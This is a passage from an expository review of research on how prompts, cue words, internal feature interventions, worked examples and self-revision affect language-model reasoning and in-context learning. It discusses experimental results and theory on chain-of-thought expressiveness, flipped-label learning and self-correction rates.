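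After the researchers removed "okay" from the midtraining text, the model almost never produced the word unprompted, but accuracy was still 38.3% when they supplied it. The cue already helped at the end of pretraining, before the model saw the midtraining traces. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 of those traces, which also suggests that how often a word opens them is not enough to explain its effect as a cue. Both words probably got much of their effect from the pretraining text, which was far larger.

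Accuracy without any cue also rose after the edits, and the experiments do not show why, so openings should be compared within the same run. Accuracy with "Chicken" went from 11 points below accuracy with no cue to 14 points above it, a reversal too large for the general rise to explain. Each version of the text had only one training run at this scale, but the pattern recurred when Wang and colleagues renamed "alright" as "duck", repeated the experiment on a different model, SmolLM3-3B, and trained Olmo on the full 100 billion tokens. In that longer run, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on unedited text.

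A similar edit to the training text changed how well an instruction in the prompt worked. The researchers replaced "step by step" throughout the midtraining text with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and trained the model again, this time supplying no opening words. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, while accuracy with "Think step by step" rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. The effect is much smaller than the one for "chicken", but "duck duck goose", which describes no procedure, came to work about as well as "step by step". The final difference between them is too small to mean much.

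These edits changed which words called up the reasoning but left the worked solutions otherwise unchanged, so they explain how a cue gets its effect but not how the model learned to solve problems. Olmo and SmolLM3 may also be unusually responsive to such cues, because their training text repeatedly pairs the same few openings with reasoning. A longer instruction, such as one that names a method, could give a model information that "duck duck goose" cannot.

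### Triggering reasoning from inside the network

If an instruction calls up a behaviour the model already has, changing the network's internal activity should be able to produce the same behaviour without the instruction. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, using six models that had already had instruction tuning or similar training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment.

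They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K questions, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once with a request for the answer alone. For each feature k, they compared its average activity at the first generated token:

Δz_k = μ_k(step by step) − μ_k(direct)

The researchers took the features with the largest differences and tested which of them improved results when raised artificially. In the final tests, they raised the chosen features only while the model was producing its first token.

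Raising a single feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct increased its accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% with the step-by-step prompt. Raising one feature in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct increased accuracy from 46.7% to 88.8%, compared with 96.1% with the prompt. The larger model wrote an average of 53 tokens with the feature raised and 268 with the prompt. Smaller models from other families needed five or ten features.

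The direct prompt told the models not to explain their answers, which may help explain their low starting scores. Models of this kind often write out their steps unless told not to, so much of the gain may come from undoing that instruction. The experiment shows that a small internal change can switch a model into step-by-step working, but not that the model reasons better than it would with an ordinary request.

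He and colleagues also tested whether the feature was tracking the style of step-by-step text rather than the reasoning. In a pseudo-reasoning prompt, they told the model to restate the problem in steps, using words such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but to do no calculation before giving the answer. The feature was even less active under this prompt than under the direct one. Prompts such as "Solve the problem carefully", which do not mention steps, activated it strongly.

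The control makes it unlikely that the feature simply follows those connecting words. But the pseudo-reasoning prompt both changed the style and forbade calculation, so the feature could still be responding to a request to work something out rather than to the working itself. Its activity peaked early in the response and then faded, and was unrelated to whether the final answer was right, which supports this reading. He and colleagues describe the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode.

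In another experiment, they suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it processed a step-by-step prompt and wrote its response. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed about as long (479 tokens compared with 421), so length was evidently not enough to produce correct answers. Suppressing 25 features at every token may also have harmed the network more generally. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, did not fall, but it started at 18.8%, which is below chance, and so had little room to drop.

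Raising the feature and giving the cue may work in the same way. When He and colleagues raised the feature in the smaller Llama model, the most probable first token changed from an answer-like symbol or number to "Let", as in "Let's". Raising it after the first token had much less effect. The feature may therefore work mainly by making the model start with a good opening word. Raising the feature while holding the first word fixed would help show whether it has an effect apart from that word.

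### Fixed weights and new abilities

A short argument seems to make all of these experiments unnecessary:

1. A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged.
2. The weights determine what the model can do.
3. So a prompt cannot add an ability, and anything a model does when prompted, it could do before.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Whether the weights determine what the model can do depends on what "can do" means. They determine the probabilities of the next token for any given input, but not what the input is or how many times the network runs. Installing a program doesn't change a computer's processor either, yet most people would say the computer can now do something new.

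The number of runs matters because a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and information goes through each layer once per run from input to output. A long chain of operations in which each depends on the last may need more layers than one run provides. Writing down intermediate results, as in the cafeteria problem, lets the network continue the chain over several runs.

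Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this for arithmetic. To avoid rounding, they used whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Modulo 7, for example, (3 + 5) × 2 − 4 becomes 1 × 2 − 4, then 2 − 4, then 5. Each written step carries out one operation and copies the rest.

They first considered a network that has to give the result immediately. If the number of layers is fixed and the width grows only polynomially with the length of the expression, there is some length at which no setting of the weights lets the network evaluate every expression correctly. When the network can write out its steps, five layers and a fixed width are enough for expressions of any length. They proved a similar pair of results for systems of linear equations.

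Feng and colleagues explain the difference by effective depth. Without written steps, the depth of the computation is the number of layers, but written steps increase it with each token, because each token depends on the ones before. The impossibility result relies on the conjecture that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that certain highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NC¹ contains those solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers widely believe the conjecture, but the works discussed here do not prove it.

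In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute in general. Their main results for an input of length n are as follows.

| Written steps | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory of about log n |
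| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A machine with a fixed number of states can keep track of five cups as someone rearranges them, because five cups have only 120 possible orders. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the network writes the current state after each move. To produce the next state, it looks up the last one it wrote and the next move in the input, then applies a fixed rule, so it never has to work through the whole sequence in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives tracking rearrangements of five objects as an example of a task that researchers widely conjecture is outside TC⁰, but that a transformer can do by writing a number of steps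 proportional to the input's length.

This division remains in more recent theory. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

The positive results assume networks that differ somewhat from real ones. Merrill and Sabharwal idealise attention, the operation that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens. They also slightly generalise normalisation, which rescales the activity between layers, and let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text length. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. The limits on networks without intermediate steps apply more directly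 to trained networks, because training cannot produce a solution that no choice of weights allows.

Those limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so they do not imply that a large model needs written steps for a word problem with three additions. Whether a given model can answer such a problem directly has to be tested. Feng and colleagues did find the expected difference in networks they trained themselves. Those trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough step-by-step solutions learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs. The step-by-step solutions had taught the networks which steps to write.

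### New strategies or usable ones

The fixed-weights argument is therefore wrong if "anything a model does when prompted, it could do before" means that the model could do it in one pass. A prompt that gets a model to write out steps can let it solve problems that no network of its size could answer in one pass, because the network runs many more times, with the steps it has already written as input.

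This does not make the strategy new, because the weights in the arithmetic construction by Feng and colleagues already contain the rule for carrying out one operation and copying the rest. Writing makes the strategy usable by letting the network apply the rule as often as the expression requires, so by the working definitions this is activation. Olmo's "Okay" is also activation, since the base model sometimes produced the same kind of solution unprompted. Written steps make longer computations possible, but the length controls in the cue study show that a model can write thousands of extra tokens without making good use of them.

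A prompt can also supply the strategy itself. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt and can write enough steps. The prompt contains a program in a simple language, with instructions to move along a tape, read or write a 0 or 1, and jump to another instruction. The transformer runs the program and records its progress in the steps it writes. It cannot have all the answers stored, because there are infinitely many computable functions and its size is finite.

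The proof by Qiu and colleagues refutes the general claim that a prompt cannot add an ability to a model whose weights are fixed. In their construction, the weights let the network follow programs, and the prompt supplies the method for each task, so it would be odd to say that the network already had every one of those methods. But they built the network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the proof does not show that a trained language model can follow any program reliably.

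How much a prompt adds therefore depends partly on how much of the method it contains. "Think step by step" is much closer to "chicken", which contains none of the method, than to a program, which contains all of it. It tells the model to produce intermediate steps, but the model has to find every one.

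## Whether examples in a prompt can teach a new task

Worked examples can provide much more information than an instruction such as "think step by step". Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. The model usually labels the last review correctly. It may have learned from the examples how labels go with reviews, or it may have recognised a task that appeared many times in its training and relied on what it learned then.

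Reynolds and McDonell argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) that examples often just help a model locate a task it has already learned. Min and colleagues found evidence for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, accuracy fell only slightly. A model that had to learn the task from the examples should have done much worse.

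### Random labels and abstract labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a known task from the examples and then answering from the prior. Task learning is picking up a new pairing of inputs and labels. If a model uses recognition alone, it makes no difference which label stands next to which input:

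p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new input and y is its label. The model has the example pairs on the left, and the same inputs and labels without their pairing on the right. Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt.

| Condition | Label after a favourable review | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", chosen at random | Recognition |
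| Abstract | A symbol such as 0 or 1, used consistently within the prompt | Learning |

In the abstract condition, they also removed the task description and randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt. With a fixed assignment, a model could have used existing associations, such as a tendency to treat 0 as negative.

The experiments used models with 350 million to 175 billion weights and 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples improved the result much. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones. The largest models improved steadily when given more examples with abstract labels, and with 16 examples two of them matched their accuracy with ordinary labels.

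So large models do use the pairing, but how much they learn from it is less clear. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn whether 1 stands for praise or for criticism, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do this by connecting the examples to concepts from its training, and that this could be called an advanced form of recognition.

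The random-label result is also weaker than it first looked. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured both accuracy and the probability that models assigned to the correct label. Random labels usually lowered that probability, even where accuracy hardly changed. The largest model they tested, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Min and colleagues used only 16 examples and mostly smaller models, which would have made the effect harder to see.

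The two abilities can develop separately. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested eight models at successive points in pretraining and found that scores with random labels and scores with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions.

### The Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory of how examples could work without teaching anything new, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. During pretraining, the model learns many tasks and how common each one is. The examples in a prompt are then evidence about which task is under way. If c is a task and e₁ to eₙ are the examples, Bayes' rule gives

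P(c | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(c) × P(e₁ | c) × … × P(eₙ | c)

The model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by these probabilities. The prompt changes the weights, and all the tasks come from training.

Suppose there are two candidate tasks, sentiment classification with ordinary labels and the same task with the labels flipped, so that favourable reviews are "negative". Ordinary labels start out a million times more likely. People mislabel 10% of reviews under either scheme, so a favourable review has a 0.9 chance of being marked "negative" under flipped labels and a 0.1 chance under ordinary ones. Each such example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of flipped labels by nine. Six examples multiply the odds by 531,441, which still leaves ordinary labels ahead by about 1.9 to 1. A seventh raises the factor to 4,782,969 and puts flipped labels ahead by about 4.8 to 1.

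Even if the initial odds were a trillion to one against the flipped scheme, just 13 examples would reverse them. But if the flipped scheme starts with a probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. A probability of zero also stays zero in the formula Li and Liu use for reward training.

On this account, a prompt can teach a new task only if the model gives that task some initial weight, but the task need not have appeared in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) examined small models trained on mixtures of tasks, including regression problems. When the training tasks had little variety, the models behaved as if only those tasks were possible. With more variety, they behaved as if any task from the same family were possible, including ones they had never seen. A large language model may likewise give some weight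 to the rule "use whatever labels the examples use", which would cover countless labeling schemes that nobody has written down. If so, a prompt could teach many new tasks even if models only select among tasks that already have some weight.

The mathematical result is also narrow. Xie and colleagues showed that an ideal predictor would behave this way if its training text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states) and the tasks were distinguishable enough. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, this does not prove that models treat ordinary prompts the same way, so researchers have to test that directly.

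### Departures from the Bayesian ideal

If one fixed task produced all the examples, their order should not matter. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, with the ordinary labels first, the flipped labels first, or the two alternating. The order changed the models' predictions, which leaned towards whichever labelling came last. A Bayesian learner that expected the labelling rule to change partway through would also favour recent examples, so this result counts mainly against the simplest version of the theory.

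Performance on consistently flipped labels is harder to reconcile with the account. The models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but even with the longest prompts they could take, their confidence plateaued below what it reached with ordinary labels. In the worked example above, confidence would keep rising towards certainty. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once the number of examples grew.

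More examples can lower accuracy. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on a set of science questions with 256 examples in the prompt and 73% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on another task peaked at 256 examples and then slowly declined. These drops are small and may reflect the difficulty of handling long inputs more than how models weigh evidence.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a test in which six base models decided whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples in the prompt had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, since eight identical labels are good evidence that the task is to write "cat" every time.

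Liu's stronger challenge to the account uses nonsense labels. When the examples were labelled with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat such varied nonsense as uninformative and return to the sensible answer. But the examples were informative about the form of the answer. All eight used one of the five words, so a Bayesian learner could reasonably conclude that it should pick one of them.

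Models follow Bayes' rule much better when they can write out the calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins with randomly generated properties, gave models initial probabilities and experimental results, and compared the models' updated probabilities with the exact ones. Without written reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten experimental results. With access to code, they also came close in cases that have no exact formula. This shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule as a written procedure, but not that its next-token predictions follow the rule by themselves.

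### Flipped labels

Flipped labels make the examples in a prompt contradict what the model learned in training, so researchers have used them to measure how far examples can override that learning. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports an influential experiment in which the researchers gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They still scored answers against the ordinary labels, so accuracy would fall towards 0% if a model followed the examples perfectly and stay the same if it ignored them.

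When the researchers flipped every label in the examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was following the examples most of the time. The accuracy of small models changed little. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, even at 175 billion weights, so size alone did not determine whether a model followed the flipped labels. The researchers concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in training emerges as models get larger. However, larger models do worse on some changed-rule problems, discussed later.

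Instruction tuning made it harder for examples in a prompt to override what a model had already learned. With all labels flipped, Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% accuracy against the original labels, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50%. The tuned models were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so they had not lost the ability to learn from examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although none of that training used them. The base models could already follow flipped labels to some extent, so the further training seems to have reactivated an ability that instruction tuning had suppressed.

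Researchers disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from a prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that models with as few as 7 billion weights partly followed flipped labels, which contradicts the claim that small models ignore them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a passage in the prompt. But Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels at all.

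Krishna Kumar's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. For a prediction f(x), a true label y* and a flipped label φ(y*), the measure is

P[f(x) = y* and f(x) = φ(y*)]

A prediction counts only if it equals both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible because flipping always changes the label. Every model therefore scores zero, whether it follows the flipped labels perfectly, ignores them or answers at random, so the score gives no information about the models.

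The useful evidence is how often the answers matched the flipped labels. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the five tasks with two labels. It excludes answers that matched neither label.

| Task | Ordinary label, no examples | Ordinary label, eight flipped examples | Flipped label, eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
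| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

The last two columns add up to 100 because every answer matches one label or the other. On film reviews, eight flipped examples ruined the model's ordinary performance but did not make it apply the opposite rule. Its answers matched the flipped labels close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. On duplicate questions, flipped examples raised accuracy on the ordinary labels by 31 points. Presumably the model recognised the task from the examples, used its own idea of what the labels meant, and ignored which label each example had been given.

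These results support a narrower conclusion than Krishna Kumar's. The prompts still told the model to classify each review as positive or negative, so the instruction contradicted the examples. They also contained at most eight examples in total, compared with 16 per class in the 2023 experiment. Either factor could leave a model halfway between two rules, and more examples or a matching instruction might have led it to follow the rule in the examples.

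Following a flipped rule is harder when the task itself is difficult. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a puzzle in which the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, examples in the prompt worked very poorly, while fine-tuning worked significantly better.

### When a definition conflicts with the model's own

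Many people need a model to apply their own definition of a familiar word. One website may count any disruptive message as toxic, while another counts only attacks on a protected group. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five sets of messages that people had labelled using different definitions. They first gave each model only the name of the category, then added the official definition, four examples, or both. They also tried prompts selected by an automatic optimiser.

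These additions corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for the smaller Mistral-Small-24B, and it did not rise consistently with model size. When a model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong answer, the rate was 20.8%.

This correction rate is lower than random guessing would give, because with two possible labels a random guess corrects half of all errors. Random guessing would also spoil half of the correct answers, so the correction rate has to be read together with overall accuracy. Average accuracy was 80.3% with the name alone, 82.0% with the definition and 81.5% with four examples, so the extra information helped only slightly.

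The models did respond to the definition in the prompt. Casanova and colleagues substituted definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions made models label too few messages toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and most of the broad ones made them label too many, by up to 13 points. Changing the definition therefore shifted how readily a model called a message toxic, but did much less to improve its decisions about individual messages.

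In another test, the researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Within each dataset, models whose explanation was closer to the official definition tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41). One would expect this pattern if models mostly recognise a category and apply their own concept of it, though a correlation cannot establish the cause.

Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous messages or doubtful human labels, which no prompt could fix. Very short messages such as "noob" were hard to judge because their meaning depended on a conversation the model didn't have. Four examples are also few for teaching what a disputed concept includes.

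### Languages and rules absent from training

The best way to look for a new task learned from a prompt is to use material that could not have been in the training data. Kossen and colleagues took private messages that two of them had sent each other and asked models to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better still. Training could not have taught the models how either person writes, so they must have learned that from the examples. But training may well have taught them how to compare writing styles in general.

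Unfamiliar languages allow a more demanding test. Researchers gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with almost no written text, and found that the models translated fairly well but worse than a person with the same materials. Later work suggested that most of the benefit came from the book's translated sentences and little from its explanations of grammar.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) removed the translated sentences from the prompt. They used a program to generate pairs of artificial languages, each with its own vocabulary, and gave the model only the rules linking the two languages and a sentence to translate. One rule might move the verb from before its object to after it, while other rules pair individual words. To translate, the model has to work out the structure of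 the sentence, reorder its parts and replace each word. The rules also generate the correct translation, so the researchers could require an exact match.

GPT-5 was almost always right on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. This is good evidence that a model can apply rules it has never seen before, without examples or training. Accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from hundreds of rules to thousands, and it fell noticeably once sentences were longer than 20 words. Typical mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, inventing a word, or leaving one untranslated.

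The pattern of failures is evidence about priors. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages put the object first and the subject last, yet translating into that order was about as easy as translating into the English order, so an unusual rule was not an obstacle in itself. Accuracy did depend on the script, and was highest with Latin letters, lower with Cyrillic, lower again with Hebrew, and very poor with Hebrew vowel marks.

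Information in a prompt helps most when the model did not learn it in training. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested translation from existing constructed languages, such as Klingon and Interlingua, and added word lists to the prompt. The lists raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores on a 100-point measure of textual overlap by an average of 9.8 points for languages with invented vocabularies and 5.1 points for languages that borrow their words from natural ones. The model could already guess many of the borrowed words, so the lists gave it less new information.

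Training can improve a model's ability to use such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for good translations when the prompt contained information about the language. The models then made better use of similar information about languages that were not included in that training.

Longer and more realistic material is much harder. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 documents containing material such as invented legal systems, new game rules and altered scientific definitions, along with 1,899 tasks based on them. GPT-5.1, which stronger models have since replaced, did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. A model given the tasks without the documents solved less than 1%, so nearly all successes depended on information in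 the prompt.

The low score partly reflects strict marking. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on its list, and the average list has about 17, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would solve only about 24% of tasks with 17 requirements. But the models nearly always had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or document. Twelve methods for helping models use this material did only a little better than including it in the prompt.

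All of these successes involve new rules or facts, but it is doubtful that any involves a new reasoning strategy. GPT-5 had never seen the artificial grammars, but it had probably already learned to look up words and apply rewriting rules. By the working definitions, the prompt supplied the content and activated a strategy for using it.

To test whether examples in a prompt can teach a new task, researchers need to know what the model's training left out. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained models from scratch on 88 billion tokens of text filtered to match the US elementary-school curriculum, excluding concepts taught after fifth grade. Examples in the prompt improved performance on material within the curriculum, but not meaningfully on material beyond it. However, the largest of these models had only 5 billion weights, and Pan and colleagues found that larger models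 learn more from examples, so a larger model with the same restricted training might improve on material beyond the curriculum.

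## What a model gains by revising its own answer

In intrinsic self-correction, the second prompt adds no facts about the problem, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had, from the extra computation, or from a procedure the prompt describes. A second pass corrects some wrong answers and changes some right ones to wrong, so average scores can hide both effects.

### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

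Accuracy after revision (A₁) equals accuracy before it (A₀), plus the share of all answers that changed from wrong to right (R), minus the share that changed from right to wrong (S):

A₁ = A₀ + R − S

By definition, a model's accuracy after revision equals its initial accuracy plus the share of all answers it corrects, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. For example, Stav and colleagues gave Mistral Large 234 logic problems. The model first solved 81 (34.6%). On revision it corrected 76 wrong answers (32.5%) and changed five right answers to wrong ones (2.1%), so it finished with 152 right answers, or 65.0% (34.6 + 32.5 − 2.1).

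Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, express the same relation as two rates. If k is the share of right answers that a model keeps and r is the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

A₁ = k × A₀ + r × (1 − A₀)

Mistral Large kept 94% of its right answers (k) and repaired 50% of its wrong ones (r). If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches r / (1 − k + r), whatever the initial accuracy. With Mistral's rates that limit would be about 89%, so a model with the same rates that started at 95% would lose accuracy by revising. The real limit may be lower, because the problems still answered wrongly after each round are probably harder to repair. Still, Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models on eight datasets. When they artificially changed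 the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

A model can correct wrong answers without recognising any mistakes. Suppose it solves a question in 40% of attempts, and on the second pass it ignores its first answer and tries again. It will go from wrong to right 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and from right to wrong equally often. Corrections are therefore evidence that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones only if they clearly outnumber the right answers it changes to wrong ones.

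### Early hopes and wavering answers

*Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) helped make self-correction popular. In this method, a model writes feedback on its own output, revises the output, and can repeat the process several times. The method improved results on some tasks. However, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that when models had no labels showing which answers were right, self-correction did not improve their reasoning and often lowered their accuracy.

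If an experimenter uses labels to limit revision to wrong answers, the model can't spoil a right one, so k is 1. The formula then gives a ceiling of 100% for any model that sometimes corrects a mistake, and even random guessing would eventually reach that ceiling.

Without labels, some models changed their answers almost regardless of whether they were right. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models 3,270 yes/no questions, followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and told them to think and answer again. Llama-3.1-8B overturned 58.8% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 49.2%. These figures imply that it also corrected about 67% of its wrong answers. Over ten rounds of such prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of questions.

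Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer over the wrong one, and found very similar patterns after "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." The model apparently treated a neutral question as a sign that it had made a mistake, which is often what the question means in conversation. OpenAI's o1-preview changed a smaller share of its right answers, 13.2%, but its accuracy still fell by 4.9 points. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

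### Tasks where revision helps

More recent results depend heavily on the task. In a June 2026 study, Stav and colleagues tested revision on logic formulas, general reasoning, expert questions and word games. The logic task, known as SAT, uses formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The model must choose values that satisfy every clause. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the clauses.

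The table shows accuracy in percent before and after revision. BBEH is BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, here with multiple-choice answers. The last column shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fourth.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
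|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

SAT had the largest gains, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers there. On the other tasks in the table, models spoiled up to 13.25%. Across the 23 tasks within BBEH, the average gain from revision also tended to be larger when answers were easier to check, as rated by two language models (correlation 0.65). Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there is little to check.

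However, the SAT revision prompt told the model to check the assignment clause by clause, and the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues made sure their revision prompts added no facts about the problems, but the checking procedure could account for much of the gain. Giving the same instruction in the first prompt would show how much of the gain depends on a second pass.

Some of the smaller gains look more like new guesses than corrections. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, about what one would expect from a fresh attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, it began with 22 right answers out of 200. After revision it had kept only 5 of those but got 22 others right, which raised its score by 2.5 points.

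The strongest model gained the least. On SAT this was unavoidable because it started at 97%, but on BBEH it had room to improve and still gained only about a point. This may be because strong reasoning models already check their work while writing the first answer.

In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its clues, it replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Frequent replacement alone doesn't explain the drop, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29. There is no single right clue to check against, so the result depends on whether the model's second idea is better than its first.

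### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because nothing leads it to use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continued. After the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", a model whose response began with the answer 3 stopped without correcting it. The model did correct the same wrong answer when it was in the user's message.

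Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training for reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

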